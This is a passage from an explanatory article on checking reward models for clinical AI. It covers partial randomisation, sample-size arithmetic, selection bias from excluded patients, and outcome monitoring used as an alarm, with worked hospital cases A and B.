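Liao and colleagues try to recover the true rewards by combining several datasets. One might have an instrument, and another a proxy for the hidden factor or a negative control. They choose the policy with the best worst-case value given the remaining statistical uncertainty. This could be less cautious than assuming the worst about every unseen outcome. But the datasets must share the relevant causes and effects, and the proxies must carry enough information about the hidden factor. If either assumption is wrong, the estimated range of values may be narrow and still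 exclude the true value.

### Randomising a small share of cases

Even a small randomised sample can show that a reward model's scores are wrong. Suppose the hospital in Case A could randomly assign 100 patients with this record to treatment and 100 to no treatment. The expected success rates would be 80% with treatment and 76% without. The 95% confidence intervals would run from about 72% to 88% with treatment and from about 68% to 84% without, so they would exclude the model's respective scores of 90% and 60%.

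Ranking the two treatments would take a much larger sample. The interval for the difference between them would run from about −7 to +15 points. The hospital would need about 1,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points.

Doctors who know about the contraindication would also have to keep those patients out of the experiment. Among the remaining patients, 90% would do well with treatment and 80% without it. The experiment would seem to confirm the model's score for treatment because it left out the patients for whom that score is most misleading. The developer must therefore train the model to apply the result only to patients whom doctors would have allowed into the experiment. If the record doesn't identify them, the system has to ask the doctor before making a recommendation.

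The system could show clinicians a random 5% of the recommendations it would otherwise suppress. Evidence would accumulate slowly because clinicians still decide whether to follow each recommendation. If 1,000 recommendations a month would otherwise be suppressed, clinicians would see 50 of them, and if they accepted a fifth, only 10 decisions a month would change. That may be enough to find out that experienced clinicians like the advice, but it would take a long time to learn whether patients benefit.

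### Using outcomes as an alarm

Outcomes can still be useful if the developer doesn't train on them or let them automatically reject a model. A hospital could write down the results it expects before introducing the system and investigate if the actual results differ. In Case A, the reward model predicts that 90% of patients will do well if doctors always follow it. After 1,000 patients, only 80% have done well, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 82%, so the prediction was clearly wrong.

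The hospital should also compare the result with its earlier success rate, because a system can miss its prediction and still help. In Case B, 88% of patients do well, which is below the predicted 90% but above the earlier 84%. In Case A, the rate falls from 84% to 80%. With 1,000 patients before and 1,000 after, the interval for that fall is about 1 to 7 percentage points.

This comparison distinguishes the two cases because doctors have now treated the patients whose outcomes were missing. It could still mislead if this year's patients were sicker or the hospital changed something else. Introducing the system on randomly chosen wards first would help separate its effect from these changes.

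After an alarm, staff should find out what happened before changing the reward model. They could examine the charts of patients who did badly, ask doctors what they would have done differently, and check whether the system received the correct inputs. In the example with the sicker patients, they might find that doctors had mostly treated those who looked worst, and keep the good model that an automatic check would have rejected. If they found a contraindication instead, they could start recording it before the system gives its advice.

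The alarm comes only after some patients have been harmed. In Case A, always following the model means 40 fewer good outcomes per 1,000 patients. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Watching outcomes after introduction may be enough for a system that suggests an extra blood test, but a system that controls a drug infusion would need stronger evidence before use.
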